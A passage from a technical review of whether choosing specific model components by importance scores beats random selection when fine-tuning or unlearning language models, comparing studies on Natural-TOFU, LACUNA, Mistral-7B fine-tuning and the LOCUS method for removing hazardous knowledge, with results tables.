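| Storage score | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Fisher information (FILA) | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradients (MemFlex) | 8 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Causal effects (Projected Causal) | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

On Natural-TOFU, random selection beat seven of the nine informed methods under both objectives. The Intervention Score beat random selection by only 0.003 with NPO and 0.002 with SimNPO, but beat the weakest method by 0.134 and 0.293. On LACUNA, however, random selection was last or next to last.

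Finding the planted weights can't be the main reason that informed methods did better on LACUNA. Qian and colleagues selected whole columns of a layer's weight table, and Boglioni and colleagues had scattered the planted weights at random, so every column contained about the same share of them. The successful methods probably picked columns that were effective to change for some other reason. The two tests also used different models, so the data alone may not explain the reversal.

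Changing only the objective also changed the methods' ranking. Projected Causal fell from first to eighth on LACUNA when SimNPO replaced NPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. Qian and colleagues used their own score to choose weights on Natural-TOFU, and the sets chosen for the two objectives had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.14. With that overlap, two sets of 100 columns would share about 25.

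The Intervention Score was not always the best method either. When combined with a later revision of the selected set, it beat the three methods chosen for comparison on LACUNA under each of these objectives. But under a third objective, which directly raises the loss on unwanted answers and lowers it on the rest, five of the eight other methods had higher averages, mainly because of their results on one type of fact, people's birth cities.

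### Parts that move during fine-tuning

Even a score that is right at the start of fine-tuning may become wrong later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which parts of two language models mattered for a task while fine-tuning changed every weight. At each stage they measured the effect of every connection between components, then added up the absolute changes since the start to get a distance. For example, if the effects of three connections went from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the distance would be 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8.

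The important parts moved on every task, even when the model already answered all the training examples correctly. Attention usually moved more than the MLP layers. It moved about twice as far on a task that requires copying a repeated pattern, and nearly three times as far on a set of factual questions, but the MLP layers moved slightly more on a pronoun task. The measure is a sum over connections, and these models have far more attention components than MLP ones, so part of the gap may come from that difference in number.

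To see whether the initial scores were still useful, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks in three ways. They trained all the weights, only the 800 components that scored highest at the start, or 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. They also tried to preserve the model's accuracy on a set of science questions.

Training only the located components or only random ones worked better than training everything, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. On arithmetic, Chen and colleagues varied the number of components trained from 500 to 4,000. Accuracy stayed between 71% and 76% with located components and between 72% and 75% with random ones. They report that located components did better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but a set of that size is hardly selective, since it includes nearly 80% of the model's components.

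*CircuitKIT* (2026) found the same pattern with individual weights. Across 16 combinations of scoring method and model, the average difference in accuracy between training selected weights and training random ones was −0.001. On Llama-3.2-3B, training 30% of the weights, whether selected or random, preserved general language ability better than training all of them. The original model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, was 11.05. It rose to 12.0–14.1 with selected weights, 11.7–13.9 with random ones, and 14.2–22.0 with full training.

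Chen and colleagues argue that locating the parts to change works better for knowledge, which depends more on MLP layers, than for skills, which depend more on attention. They tested this by making a model unlearn either hazardous biology or a pattern-copying skill. They measured forgetting as the error rate on the unlearned task and retention as accuracy on science questions.

| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | Retention |
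|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Pattern copying | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Pattern copying | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Pattern copying | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Located components did better than random ones by 2.0 points of forgetting on biology and 0.3 on pattern copying. The direction fits the argument, but the differences are small and come from only one task of each kind. The division also doesn't explain the results of Hase and colleagues, who edited factual knowledge in MLP layers, a case where location should have worked well.

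A more direct way to test whether the scores were outdated was to fine-tune the whole model, locate the components again, and then fine-tune only those, starting from the original weights. When the new task was arithmetic, this clearly improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions, which supports the idea that the initial scores had missed components that later became important. The method takes a lot of compute in practice, because the engineer has to fine-tune the whole model to find out which parts to fine-tune.

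Gradient-based scores may be a compromise that needs less compute, since they partly reflect how training will change the weights. Components selected with gradients moved less during training than those selected by a learned mask. A gradient-based method also reached 91% accuracy on the pronoun task, compared with 84% for the mask, but was one point behind on arithmetic. Kialy and Ben-Artzi also used gradients, and the components they selected clearly outperformed random ones in a vision transformer.

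### Unlearning tests in which location helped

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) give some of the best recent evidence for choosing parts by their scores. They removed hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from three language models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights. Their method, LOCUS, pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, runs the model on both, and swaps activations between the two runs. A module scores highly if inserting its harmless activation into the hazardous run lowers the model's preference for the correct hazardous answer, or if inserting its hazardous activation into the harmless run raises that preference.

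Das and Roy rank individual weights within the selected modules by the size of weight times gradient, the score that can't separate a from b in the opening example. Their method, LOCUS, also removes directions associated with the hazardous knowledge, then fine-tunes with updates that avoid directions important for other abilities.

To test the choice of modules, Das and Roy applied the same intervention to many random sets of the same size. For small and medium-sized sets, intervening on the located modules generally reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions much more than intervening on random ones. The gap narrowed as the sets grew, because a large random set is likely to include many of the relevant modules by chance.

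This is stronger evidence than a comparison with full fine-tuning, because it separates the choice of modules from the benefit of changing fewer of them. But modules differ in size, so sets with equal numbers of modules may contain different numbers of weights. The comparison also measured only the fall in hazardous accuracy, which could come from damaging modules that the model uses for everything.

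Another experiment partly addresses the second objection. When Das and Roy replaced the located modules with a non-specific set and kept the rest of LOCUS, the balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities worsened in all three models. Leaving out either of the other stages did less harm.

The size of the update set mattered as well. On Qwen3-8B, which originally answered 62.1% of the hazardous questions correctly, the results were:

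| Share of weights LOCUS could change | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Other abilities retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

Changing five times as many weights increased forgetting by 2.4 points but reduced other abilities by 4.3 points. Even with LOCUS, enough retraining on hazardous material restored much of the lost knowledge, though more slowly than with the other methods.

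### What separates the cases

The choice of which parts to train has more chance to matter when only a few are trained, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues trained about a fifth of the components in their main comparison, and *CircuitKIT* trained 30% of the weights. Random sets that large will usually contain plenty of useful parts. But training a small set doesn't guarantee that the choice will matter. On Natural-TOFU, Qian and colleagues trained about 6 million weights, less than 0.1% of an 8-billion-weight model, and random selection still came close to the best methods.

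The kind of change matters at least as much. Replacing a fact only requires overriding the old answer, which can be done at many layers. Removing a fact so that an attacker can't recover it is harder, because any copy that survives may resurface. This may help explain why choosing the location helped Boglioni and colleagues so much, who tested whether attacks could recover the facts, and helped Hase and colleagues so little, who ran no such attacks even when they erased facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), an earlier study, also distinguishes components that affect the output from those that look up the fact, and compares both kinds with random sets that have the same number of weights.

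The model's internal organisation also limits how selectively it can be changed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. Under all three methods tested, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from the rest could forget it with less damage. In *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) reach a related conclusion about their own earlier work on locating neurons. A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so one weight often serves several tasks, and freezing the apparently irrelevant neurons can't fully separate those tasks.

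Recomputing the scores during training should help if different parts become important, but so far the evidence that this works with little extra compute is weak. Qian and colleagues reconsidered their choice of columns once, after 160 of 200 steps, and replaced at most 10% of them. This improved six of twelve runs with the third LACUNA objective. It couldn't worsen any, because the method ran the alternatives to the end, including the unchanged set, and kept whichever scored best. The median gain was only 0.0025, on scores of around 100. Such a late and small revision could hardly have made up for a bad initial choice, so we can't tell much from it about whether an earlier one would help.

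These studies changed facts, skills and hazardous knowledge rather than a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, so their rankings may not carry over. For a shortcut, the engineer can score each part by the predicted effect of the planned correction, using examples in which the cue and the label disagree and the same loss and optimiser as the planned training. The engineer can then recompute the scores after a short trial run. If the top-scoring parts have changed substantially, it is better to return to the original weights and compare the old set, the new set and several random sets than to continue with the first choice.
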